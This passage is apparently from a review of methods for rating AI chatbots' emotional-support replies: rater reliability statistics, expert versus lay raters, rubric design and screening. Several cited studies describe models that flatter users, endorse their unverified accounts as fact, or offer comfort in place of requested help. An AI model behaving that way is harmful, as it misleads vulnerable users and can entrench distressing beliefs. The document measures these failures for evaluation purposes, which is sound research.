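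The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in the interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4.

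This pattern also explains why alpha can be negative. Suppose one rater gives five replies 3, 4, 5, 4 and 4, and another gives every reply a 2. ICC(2,1) and weighted kappa are both 0, because the second rater doesn't distinguish between the replies. Alpha is −0.65, because two scores for the same reply are further apart, on average, than two scores picked at random from the table. Liljequist and colleagues derive the same effect for an older ICC formula that also ignores who gave each score. A negative alpha can therefore come from a large difference in strictness, and doesn't show that the raters ranked the replies in opposite orders.

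Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement wouldn't remove it. For boundaries, the evidence about the cause is convincing, because 332 twos are too many to be accidental. The evidence is thinner for the other factors. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we can't tell how often they would have given the same score again. They explained their outlooks only after rating, and people are good at finding reasons for what they have already done. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries also correlated at 0.90, which suggests a single general impression more than two separate judgments.

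The paper is also unclear about whether a high score on the harm scales means more harm or less. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later takes C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies. If the first description is right, C considered the replies nearly harmless but inadequate.

The study has other limits. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists to differ in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat, so a more uniform panel would probably agree more. All three trained in the United States. The messages were synthetic, and each psychiatrist saw a single reply instead of a conversation. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that experts can disagree this much, and ask for replication with other panels before anyone generalises from it.

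### What averaging repairs

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to add raters, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k similar raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For empathy, r is 0.204, so the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of (3 × 0.204) / (1 + 2 × 0.204), or 0.435, as in the table.

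The formula can also be used to find how many raters are needed for a target reliability. Reaching 0.80 would take 16 psychiatrists for empathy, 10 for active listening and 42 for boundaries. These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for empathy runs from 0.158 to 0.252, which corresponds to a range of 22 down to 12 psychiatrists, and a sample of three gives little evidence of how much the next 13 would vary.

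The formula also makes published figures comparable. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026), trained psychology students scored therapists' remarks for several parts of empathy. The reported reliabilities, between 0.63 and 0.83, are for the average of three students' scores. For a single student, they range from about 0.37 for expressing warmth to 0.61 for exploring the client's experience. These are still higher than the psychiatrists' 0.204, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison of 0.83 with 0.204 would suggest.

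Single-rater agreement can also be low for qualities other than empathy. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a 2026 comparison of AI answers about spinal surgery, single-rater ICCs ran from 0.15 for relevance to 0.52 for quality, and ICCs for the average of three raters ran from 0.35 to 0.77. The paper classes average-rater ICCs below 0.50 as poor, so the psychiatrists' 0.435 for empathy would be "poor" there but "fair" by the convention Jafari and colleagues use. Liljequist and colleagues sensibly say that whether an ICC is good enough depends on what the scores are for.

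Adding raters reduces only random error, so it can't correct a mistake that all of them make. Such a mistake can even raise the ICC. The variance between replies is supposed to reflect real differences in quality, but it also includes differences caused by a bias the raters share. If all of them mark down every reply that names a hidden feeling, those replies get consistently low scores, which the ICC counts as reliability.

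In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026), two raters without medical training read patients' questions to doctors and decided whether each called for an emotional response. In 100 cases, GPT-4o flagged a serious symptom that called for one and the raters didn't. The first author reviewed 25 of these and judged that GPT-4o was right in 40% of them, often because the raters had overlooked how serious a chronic or life-threatening condition was, and that it had overreacted to vivid but minor pain in 44%. The rest were borderline. This was one person's review of only 25 cases, and a clinician might have sorted them differently. Even so, an agreement statistic would have counted the raters' matching answers as a success in every case, including those where the first author thought they were wrong.

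Averaging scores can also hide differences of principle among raters. Suppose psychiatrists with the three outlooks score the pointed reply to the exam message, which suggested shame. The safety-minded psychiatrist gives it a 4 because it does no harm, the one concerned with engagement gives it a 2 because the man may feel caught out, and the third gives it a 3. All three give a bland reply a 3. Both replies average 3, even though the psychiatrists disagree about the pointed one and find the bland one uninteresting. With 16 psychiatrists, the averages would be more stable but would still hide this difference.

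The average still estimates what psychiatrists like these would say on balance, which may be what a developer wants to know. But it depends on the mix of outlooks in the panel. If the developer recruits mostly safety-minded psychiatrists, the average shifts, so Jafari and colleagues are right to call aggregation a policy choice.

### Why agreement falls when the replies are good

All of these statistics depend on how much the replies differ. Suppose a panel scores an early chatbot's replies, which range from dismissive to excellent. If the variance between replies is 1.0 and the error variance (differences in rater strictness plus noise) is 0.5, ICC(2,1) is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67.

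The same people then score a much better model that rarely writes a bad reply. They are as careful as before, so the error variance is still 0.5, but the variance between replies has dropped to 0.2. The ICC is now 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. By the convention above, the panel's reliability has fallen from good to poor, even though the typical gap between two raters is the same. The evaluator would need five raters per reply to match the reliability of one rater with the weaker model.

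In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine experts scored 60 answers about the risks of sitting at work. The answers came in equal numbers from a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot and standard health leaflets. ICC(2,1) for the overall score was 0.93, which is very high. But the averages for the three sources were well apart, at 5.06, 4.47 and 4.15 on a six-point scale, while scores within a source had standard deviations of only 0.11 to 0.16. When Zhang calculated the ICC separately for each source, it was lower. The experts could reliably tell the chatbots from the leaflets, but were less consistent about which of one chatbot's answers was better.

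An evaluator can produce the same effect on purpose by adding a few terrible replies to the set. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* warns that the ICC is inflated when the cases in a reliability study vary more than those the raters will see in practice. Chen and colleagues sampled their therapists' remarks to balance the scores, which may partly explain the students' advantage over the psychiatrists.

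A narrow range of quality among the replies probably also explains some of the low ICCs in the psychiatrists' study. Four fairly capable models wrote the replies, and the three psychiatrists' ratings differed moderately in absolute terms. But a narrow range can't explain why psychiatrist A's average empathy rating was 1.24 points above psychiatrist C's, which reflects a difference between the raters.

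It helps to report raters' disagreement in scale points alongside the ICC, because a typical gap of half a point means the same thing whichever model wrote the replies. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, commits to reporting both reliability and plain agreement, and notes that reliability can be low while agreement is high. The plan calls this combination rare, but it should become more common as chatbots improve and most replies deserve a 4 or a 5.

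If agreement falls with a new model, an evaluator can also mix in some of the old model's replies, unlabelled. If the raters agree about those as well as they used to, they haven't deteriorated. They may still be missing something in the new replies, as they would if perceptive replies puzzled them and they gave every one a 3. The evaluator needs an outside check to detect this, such as the recipient's own report.

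### Asking a more concrete question

Raters agree much more when the question requires less judgment. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) built a benchmark for a failure they call goal displacement, in which a model offers comfort instead of the help a person asked for. In their example, someone who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply tells them to take their time and lean on friends, but never mentions filing for unemployment benefits.

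The researchers wrote 230 scenarios and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. Raters score each reply from 0 to 3 on whether it advances the person's stated goal, whether it deals with any hard constraint (such as having no savings), and how far comfort has replaced substance. For the third score, raters use a "deletion test", in which they mentally remove every purely supportive sentence and look at what is left. The reply gets a 0 or 1 if a complete answer remains, a 2 if the remaining answer is thin, and a 3 if almost nothing remains.

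The two researchers scored every reply, and their weighted kappas were 0.91 for the goal, 0.91 for constraints and 0.76 for displacement. They note that two people who designed a rubric together are almost bound to agree when they use it, so they give more weight to two outside raters, recruited online at £9 an hour. Those raters scored 191 of the replies and reached kappas of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79 respectively.

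Paid strangers therefore agreed far better than three psychiatrists had, though they aren't better judges of emotional support. The benchmark's 18 models ranged from weak to strong, which widens the spread of scores and raises kappa. The raters also had a rubric that settled much of what the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves. A file for each scenario lists the person's goal and the constraints that count, and written descriptions define each score. Raters who hesitate between two neighbouring scores are told to choose the lower one, which makes them more likely to agree but no more likely to be right.

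In return, a developer gets scores that other people can reproduce, and a rater who gives a 3 can show which sentences were left after the deletion. The developer can therefore track one failure across versions of a model. GPT-4o showed displacement in 17% of the scenarios designed to provoke it, and the later GPT-5.4 showed it in none.

The exam case shows what the questions leave out. The man never states a goal, so the evaluator would have to supply one, and comfort seems the natural choice. In the benchmark's 35 comfort scenarios, a reply fails by giving unwanted practical advice. Neither the warm reply nor the pointed one gives any advice, so both would pass. Two raters would probably agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure whether the man was ashamed or whether it was wise to say so.

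The scores also don't show that the advice is correct, and Ariel and Laban recommend separate tests for accuracy and safety. In a side study, two people scored 80 replies for displacement and for three forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Weighted kappa was 0.69 for accepting the user's framing, 0.64 for moral endorsement and 0.60 for displacement, but only 0.31 for validation, which is closer to the emotional side of a reply. Displacement was rare in those 80 replies, which may be why its kappa was lower than in the main study. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that experts' agreement about empathy varied with the rating scheme.

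### What to do when raters still disagree

An evaluator who finds a low kappa close to a deadline can rewrite the question, have the raters discuss their scores until they agree, or publish the disagreement.

Rewriting a factor is the best option when raters apply different standards to the same facts. The boundaries factor is a good candidate, although Jafari and colleagues call the dispute over it irreducible. Psychiatrists A and C would almost certainly agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, so two yes-or-no questions would settle those points. The developer would still have to decide whether a reply ought to include the AI reminder, and it is better to decide that openly than to let it depend on how many people like C happen to be on the panel.

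Evaluators risk keeping only the questions that produce high kappas. Raters agree more easily on whether a reply paraphrases the user than on whether it understands the user, but understanding is more important, and a model can learn to paraphrase without understanding much. Rewriting questions to raise agreement is not worthwhile if they no longer capture the quality the evaluator set out to measure.

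Discussion helps most when some raters have overlooked something. If only one rater in five notices that the man lied about his results, that rater's score counts for just a fifth of the average. In a discussion, that rater can tell the other four, who may then have a good reason to change their scores. Ariel and Laban require discussion whenever two raters differ by two points or more, and the raters must write down why they settled on the final score.

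Jafari and colleagues object that long discussion may measure conformity instead of judgment. They add that their psychiatrists understood the rubric, so agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible outlook, and that discussion presumes a correct answer. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These objections are strong when raters disagree about values, but weaker when they disagree about what the man's message implies, because he has an answer to that question, even if he is reluctant to give it.

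Raters also often disagree even after discussion. Randhawa and colleagues trained their two raters on 200 patient questions in three rounds, with a meeting after each to clear up misunderstandings. On the next 1,296 questions, the raters agreed 76% of the time about whether a warm reaction was appropriate and 69% of the time about whether the doctor should acknowledge what the patient was going through. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.52 and 0.40. In a sample of the disputed cases that depended on implied distress, more than half could be read either way. When raters meet to settle disagreements, an evaluator should calculate agreement from the scores they gave beforehand, since agreement afterwards is guaranteed.

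The third choice is to publish how the ratings vary. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they begin and then reporting scores by outlook, so that a crisis line could give more weight to clinicians who share its priorities. They would also have the system act more cautiously or bring in a person where experts strongly disagree. Randhawa and colleagues also want to keep disagreement, because different readings of a message may reflect real differences among patients.

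Someone still has to choose between two models, though, and a spread of scores doesn't settle which is better. With three raters, only one person represents each outlook, so nobody can tell which of C's scores came from a concern for culture and which from harsh marking. Some gaps are just carelessness, so reporting every gap as a philosophical disagreement would be as misleading as averaging them all away.

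With little extra work, an evaluator can check how much of the disagreement among raters is stable by having each rater score 30 or 40 of the same replies again a few weeks later, in a new order. If raters' second scores match their own first scores but not their colleagues', the disagreement is stable, and it makes sense to rewrite the question or publish the spread of scores. If raters can't reproduce their own scores, the evaluator should start with clearer instructions, shorter sessions or more raters.

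## Choosing between lay raters and trained experts

An evaluator who adds raters must choose between lay raters and trained experts. Experts are scarce and expensive, so hiring them makes sense only if they notice things that lay raters miss or judge replies by a better standard. In two recent studies, both kinds of rater scored the same conversations, and the experts did not do better on every question.

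### Experts, a crowd and a model on 200 conversations

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections, one for each rating scheme they compared. People, not chatbots, wrote all the supportive replies. The four schemes contain 21 questions in total, and three experts answered every one. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three co-wrote the paper.

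The crowd raters were online workers, and the researchers usually averaged a few workers' scores for each conversation. For three of the four collections, they reused scores that earlier teams had gathered. Three language models answered the same questions, and the main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Comparison | Median weighted kappa | Range over 21 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.84 |
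| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median score | 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.86 |
| Crowd with the experts' median score | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.70 |

The preprint reports 0.20 for the crowd in its discussion but 0.33 in its results section. The median of the 21 values in its table is also 0.33.

The 0.60 doesn't mean that Gemini is a better judge than an expert. A comparison of two experts includes both people's quirks, while the median of three experts smooths some of them out, so anything compared with that median has an advantage. The models also received a long guide to empathic listening and three examples with the experts' scores, which is more help than most of the crowd had. In a supplementary table that compares the three models under the same kind of prompt, the median kappas are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o, all lower than 0.60 but above the crowd's 0.33.

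Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the two sets of kappas correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd. Matthew Groh, a co-author, concluded in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The exception was whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, where the experts' median kappa was 0.49 and Gemini's was 0.17. A developer who relied on Gemini could therefore miss a fault that experts can see.

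### Why some questions got more agreement

The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 for practical advice, 0.76 for whether the reply explored the person's experience, and 0.69 for whether it encouraged them to say more. It fell to 0.43 for demonstrating understanding through paraphrase, and to 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings.

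Raters can recognize advice and questions from a reply's wording. But to decide whether a reply communicates understanding, they have to work out what the person feels, what the supporter meant, and whether the two match, and they can disagree at each step. Any two experts could confirm that the warm reply to the exam message contains no advice, but they could agree that the pointed reply shows understanding only if they both thought the man was ashamed.

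The Perceived Empathy scheme seems to be an exception, because the experts' agreement reached 0.60 when they predicted whether a reply would make the person feel understood. But for eight of its nine questions, their answers could be closely predicted from their answers to the others. They may have agreed on a general impression of the reply and used it to answer several questions.

With training and a clear definition, raters can agree even on something as abstract as understanding. Chen and colleagues asked trained students to rate therapists' remarks and found that warmth and reflection were the hardest parts of empathy to rate consistently. Their model's ratings agreed most closely with the students' on interpretation, with an ICC of 0.749.

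### Why the crowd scored higher

The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation, and suggest that lay raters think "it's the thought that counts". Lay raters may give credit to a supporter who clearly meant well, while experts score the words.

In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers each classified it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. In another conversation, the supporter asked whether the person had anyone to reach out to. The experts called this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it directed the person elsewhere for support, but a crowdworker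 gave it the highest score.

Disagreements like the first were common. Among the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, 48% had at least one crowdworker who thought the supporter was validating emotions or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowdworkers, because some conversations had as many as 11 of them, and a larger group is more likely to include one odd answer. Crowdworkers may also have put in less effort.

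Kumar and colleagues say that neither training nor averaging closes the gap between crowdworkers and experts. They point out that the EPITOME workers still fell short of the experts after up to an hour of training. But those workers did better than the rest of the crowd. Their kappas with the experts were 0.70 for warmth, 0.51 for exploring and 0.37 for understanding, and on warmth they agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other (0.53). We can't be confident that training made the difference, because EPITOME also has different conversations and a scale of only three points. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of a crowd would show whether training helps.

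The inflation also makes the crowd's kappas harder to interpret, because weighted kappa falls when one group scores higher than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of one point and the crowd scores every reply exactly two points higher, weighted kappa is 0.33 despite the identical rankings. An evaluator could use that crowd just as well as the experts to find out which of two models is better, but it would be useless for deciding whether a model meets a fixed standard.

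In their later paper on practising with language models, Kumar and colleagues found that lay participants reliably judged responses that met the experts' criteria to be more expressive of empathy. Groh, however, says in Northwestern University's press release *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that people who haven't practised empathic communication can't truly recognise it. Lay raters can probably recognise a clearly better reply, but have more trouble saying how good it is or what is wrong with it.

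### Whose scores match the recipient's

In the Perceived Empathy collection, recipients also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the reply made them feel, which covers six of the scheme's nine questions. Across those six, median agreement with the recipients (kappa) was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

This complicates the case for experts, because the questions ask how the reply would make the recipient feel. The experts had to predict the recipient's answer, and they did so poorly.

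Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd's advantage may be artificial. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it seems ungracious to mark down a stranger who tried to help. If the crowd was generous for a similar reason, its scores would be close to the recipients' even if the two groups shared no insight into the replies.

Inflation could produce the whole difference. Suppose the crowd's scores and the experts' scores both correlate 0.4 with the recipients' scores, and all three sets have a standard deviation of one point. If the crowd averages half a point below the recipients and the experts average two points below, weighted kappa is 0.36 for the crowd and 0.13 for the experts. These values are close to the real figures, even though the experts in this example track the recipients' feelings as well as the crowd does.

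The other possibility is that experts apply a standard that recipients don't share. Under the researchers' guide for the models, unrequested advice counts as a failure to listen, and supporters should ask permission before giving it. But some people are glad of the advice. In one of the EPITOME conversations, a person confesses to feeling nothing when a grandfather died, and the supporter replies that the same thing happened to them. An expert might object that the supporter has changed the subject to themselves, while the person who posted might be relieved to learn that someone else had felt nothing.

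An evaluator who has recipients' scores can test these explanations by subtracting each group's average from its scores before comparing the groups. If the crowd's advantage disappears, inflation explained it. If the crowd still ranks the replies more like the recipients do, the experts have a different idea of good support. Both explanations could be partly true, and with only 50 conversations the kappas are uncertain.

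Whichever explanation is right, expert scores can't replace a recipient's own report of feeling understood. They may still measure other things well, such as whether the supporter listened well by professional standards. A recipient may also enjoy a reply that a professional would have good reason to worry about.

### Agreement that lay raters overlook

Endorsement is the clearest case of such a reply. Suppose the man who failed his exam adds that his sister booked the restaurant to humiliate him. A chatbot could say that it must hurt to feel humiliated by her, ask whether she had simply expected him to pass, or tell him that she obviously meant to humiliate him. All three replies can sound warm, but the last treats his guess about her motives as a fact.

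Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured soothing, reframing and endorsement, each of which has three component behaviours. Endorsement, for example, covers agreeing with the person's account of causes and motives, agreeing about who is to blame, and raising the emotional intensity. Raters first decide whether each behaviour is present, then score its strength from 1 to 4.

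GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. Both personas scored as more soothing than the default, but they differed on the other measures, as these changes in standard deviations show.

| Compared with no persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
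|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend persona stated the user's interpretation as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist persona did. Its language was not noticeably more heated, so a rater who looked only for outrage would have missed most of the difference.

To check the judge models, two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. Then 94 US adults recruited online scored 90 replies, including those 60. Each adult read one post and scored its three replies, so each reply got about three lay ratings.

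| Measure | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators with each other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the annotators' average (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with the annotators' average (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average with the annotators' average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater, ICC(2,1) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviours both annotators saw that the lay majority also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
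| Behaviours neither annotator saw that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that both annotators had marked. They made the opposite mistake with soothing, often seeing comfort where the annotators did not, much as Kumar's crowd gave credit for good intentions.

The result of 18 out of 30 comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%. That interval is probably a little too narrow, since one reply can contribute up to three of the 30 cases. The annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40, interval 0.04 to 0.64). The 30 cases are the ones they agreed on, which are presumably plainer, so lay raters might do worse on subtle endorsement. However, subtle cases may have no agreed answer to score lay raters against.

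The average of three lay raters matched the annotators' average on endorsement about as well (0.41) as the annotators matched each other (0.40). Averaging raises the lay figure, as it does the models' figures, and Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the models outperformed the annotators. Still, the result suggests that lay people can detect endorsement to some extent, and that averaging three of their ratings gives some real information even though a single lay rater's score is almost useless here.

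The same 94 people rated the personas about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend scored 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version with no persona 2.73. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the friend and therapist as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point, and the result fell well within that limit.

Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in preference ratings. They are right that a developer who looked only at helpfulness scores would not learn that one persona endorses more than the other. But equal scores don't prove that the raters missed the difference. They may have noticed it and not minded, or the therapist's extra reframing may have pleased some and annoyed others. The personas also differed by only about a third of a standard deviation on endorsement, which might not change helpfulness scores much even if every rater cared about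 it.

The study also did not measure whether users were harmed. The researchers think that endorsement could entrench a distressing view of events. This is plausible, but they looked only at first replies, and the raters were bystanders rather than the users themselves. They also accept that endorsement can be appropriate. If the man's sister did set out to humiliate him, it may be both accurate and kind to tell him so.

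Evaluators can reuse the published rubric if they fix one contradiction. Raters are supposed to score a behaviour's strength only when the behaviour is present, but for several behaviours the lowest strength score is defined as the behaviour being absent. Two careful raters could handle this differently. One strength of the rubric is that a reply earns the top score for emotional validation only if it recognises feelings the person hasn't named, so the pointed reply to the exam message could score higher than the warm one.

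### Do clinicians rate AI replies differently?

Other studies have found that clinicians and lay people often prefer the same kinds of answers on average. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from a counselling website. Therapists had written half of the answers and AI models the other half, and the raters weren't told that AI was involved. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive.

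That doesn't show that the two groups would agree about a particular answer. Each participant rated the answers to three of the 90 questions, so the therapists gave 69 sets of ratings in total, fewer than one per question on average. The study can compare the groups' average preferences but provides little evidence about whether a therapist would catch a fault that a lay rater missed.

The survey *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* also found no significant link between having a health-related profession and rating AI replies as more empathic, but nearly everyone favoured the AI, which left little variation to explain. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated therapy messages without knowing who wrote them. Those who no longer saw patients favoured the AI messages somewhat more, but there were only five of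 them, and the difference was always under a point on a five-point scale.

Several larger projects used only clinicians as raters, and the clinicians' agreement varied widely between projects. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals rated answers from three AI models and an online therapist to 100 real questions, with five professionals rating each answer. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), averaged over the questions, was 0.83 for empathy and 0.72 for toxicity.

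OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement. Kappa, which does, would be 0.48 at 74% agreement if half of the replies were desirable, but only 0.19 if 80% were. Scores based on two categories can also change greatly with the cutoff between them. When Kumar and colleagues split one seven-point question into "high" and "low", a common accuracy score for the crowd against one expert ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending on where they drew the line.

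Clinicians agreed less in an early trial of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that 15 clinicians who rated simulated conversations gave the same rating 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately.

### Why experts agree in one study and not in another

The communication scholars in Kumar's study agreed with one another far more than the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. Weighted kappa and the single-rater ICC are similar enough to compare, so the use of different statistics doesn't explain the gap.

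| Study | Experts | Replies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Three communication scholars | Written by ordinary people | Median kappa 0.58 |
| Chi and colleagues | Two counselling annotators | One model with three personas | Kappa 0.80 for soothing, 0.40 for endorsement |
| Li and colleagues | 100 professionals, five per answer | Three models and a therapist, side by side | Alpha 0.83 for empathy |
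| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Four fairly capable models | ICC 0.204 for empathy |

Part of the gap comes from the questions. Many of Kumar's questions are about visible behaviour, such as paraphrasing, while the psychiatrists also had to judge whether replies were safe and correct, which involves clinical priorities.

How much the replies vary in quality also matters. Reddit users and online workers wrote most of the replies in Kumar's study, which ranged from thoughtful to dismissive. For three of the collections, the researchers drew only a fifth of the conversations from the top quarter of crowd scores and a fifth from the bottom quarter, so they didn't exaggerate that range by picking extremes. In CounselBench, the four sources' average empathy scores ranged from 2.72 to 4.22 on a five-point scale, and every rater saw all four answers to a question, which makes differences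 easier to spot.

I expect the questions and the spread of replies to explain more of the rest of the gap in agreement than the raters do. The raters did differ, since two of Kumar's three experts had trained together, while Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different outlooks. But the CounselBench professionals held 32 types of licence and degree and still agreed well, so varied training doesn't by itself produce poor agreement. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same experts both sets of replies and both sets of questions.

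### Which rater suits which question

The choice of rater should follow from what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Suitable rater |
|---|---|
| Does the reply ask a question, paraphrase or give advice? | One expert, or lay raters who have passed a screening test |
| How warm does the reply seem to ordinary readers? | Many lay raters, without screening |
| Did the reply make this person feel understood? | The recipient |
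| Did the reply name the right feeling? | The recipient, asked privately before seeing it |
| Does the reply treat a disputed account of events as fact? | Several trained raters |
| Is the reply acceptable for someone at risk? | Several clinicians, with their disagreements reported |

Experts are not a good substitute for the recipient in judging what the recipient feels. In the EXPRESS study, they chose a model's emotion word over the writer's own about half the time. Experts are worth their cost when raters must draw a distinction that most people don't usually draw, such as between accepting that a man feels humiliated and agreeing that his sister meant to humiliate him.

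Even then, one expert isn't enough. If a single trained rater's reliability for endorsement is 0.40, as in Chi's study, reaching 0.80 requires averaging the ratings of six such raters. With lay raters whose reliability is 0.08, it would take 46, and their average would be a stable measure of what lay people count as endorsement, which may not be what the evaluator meant. Both numbers come from small samples, so an evaluator should run a pilot before setting a budget.

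An evaluator who has only a few hours of expert time can have lay raters score every reply for warmth and have experts check a random sample for endorsement and risk. The sample should include replies that lay raters scored highly. If experts see only the low-scoring replies, they will miss those that pleased the lay raters by taking the user's side.

### Screening raters with agreed examples

Most online studies already include an attention check, but passing it shows only that someone read the text. Participants in Wang's study had to say whether a question was about a particular topic, and only two lay participants failed. A rater could pass this check without being able to tell sympathy from endorsement.

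A better test uses short replies that experts have already scored. At least three experts should score the candidates independently, and the evaluator keeps those on which they agree. Each behaviour needs examples where it is present and examples where it is absent, and warmth should vary separately from the behaviour. For the man who thinks his sister humiliated him, four replies would do:

| | Doesn't endorse | Endorses |
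|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry. It must hurt to feel she set you up." | "I'm so sorry. She set you up, and you deserved better." |
| Cool | "You believe the booking was deliberate." | "The booking was deliberate." |

A rater who marks both warm replies as endorsement is responding to tone. A rater who marks neither endorsing reply may be treating the man's account as fact, which is an easy mistake when they have only his side.

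The evaluator should count missed endorsements and false alarms separately and set a pass mark for each, because a rater who marks every reply as an endorsement will never miss one. A longer test also screens out weak raters more reliably. Suppose the test has 20 endorsing replies and a rater must catch 16 to pass that half. A rater who catches 60% of endorsements, as the lay majority did in Chi's study, has about a 5% chance of passing, while one who catches 90% has a 96% chance. With ten endorsing replies and a pass mark of eight, the weaker rater would pass about one time in six.

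Before the test, raters should see a one-sentence definition and a few scored examples, as the models did in Kumar's study, rather than a long manual, which online workers tend not to read. Li and colleagues found in their pilot that even professionals were sometimes unsure about medical advice and factual accuracy, so they added an "I am not sure" option to spare raters from guessing. The real task should include this option too, since a cluster of unsure answers can show that a question needs rewriting.

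The correct answers used to check raters must come from a source that suits the question. Experts can supply them for questions about endorsement or advice, but a test of whether raters can tell what writers feel should use the writers' own private reports.

Simulated conversations can make it easier to test raters, because the designer decides in advance how distressed the user is. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings of simulated users matched the intended level of suicide risk 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians saw less risk than the designers had intended. The clinicians may have missed real signs, or the simulated users may never have shown them, so an evaluator can't fairly fail a rater on such a conversation until someone has confirmed that the signs are in the text.

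Test examples that experts agree on are also easier than real work, because the experts have discarded the ones they disagreed about. A rater who passes the test can be trusted with clear cases, but the evaluator still needs several raters for the rest. Including a few new test replies in each batch will show whether raters who passed at the start are still paying attention by the hundredth conversation.

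## Comparing AI support with human support fairly

Evaluators often ask raters to compare a chatbot's replies with replies that people wrote, and raters usually favour the chatbot's. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pools recent papers and preprints on the question to support *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites the pooled estimate for short replies as a Cohen's d of 0.55 in favour of AI.

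Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. The size of the AI's lead depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Which people the AI beat

The most striking claim comes from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, half about good experiences and half about bad ones. In two experiments, ten online workers replied to every account, and the researchers kept the replies of the five workers ranked highest by a panel of students and assistants. In two other experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis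 line wrote the replies. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account.

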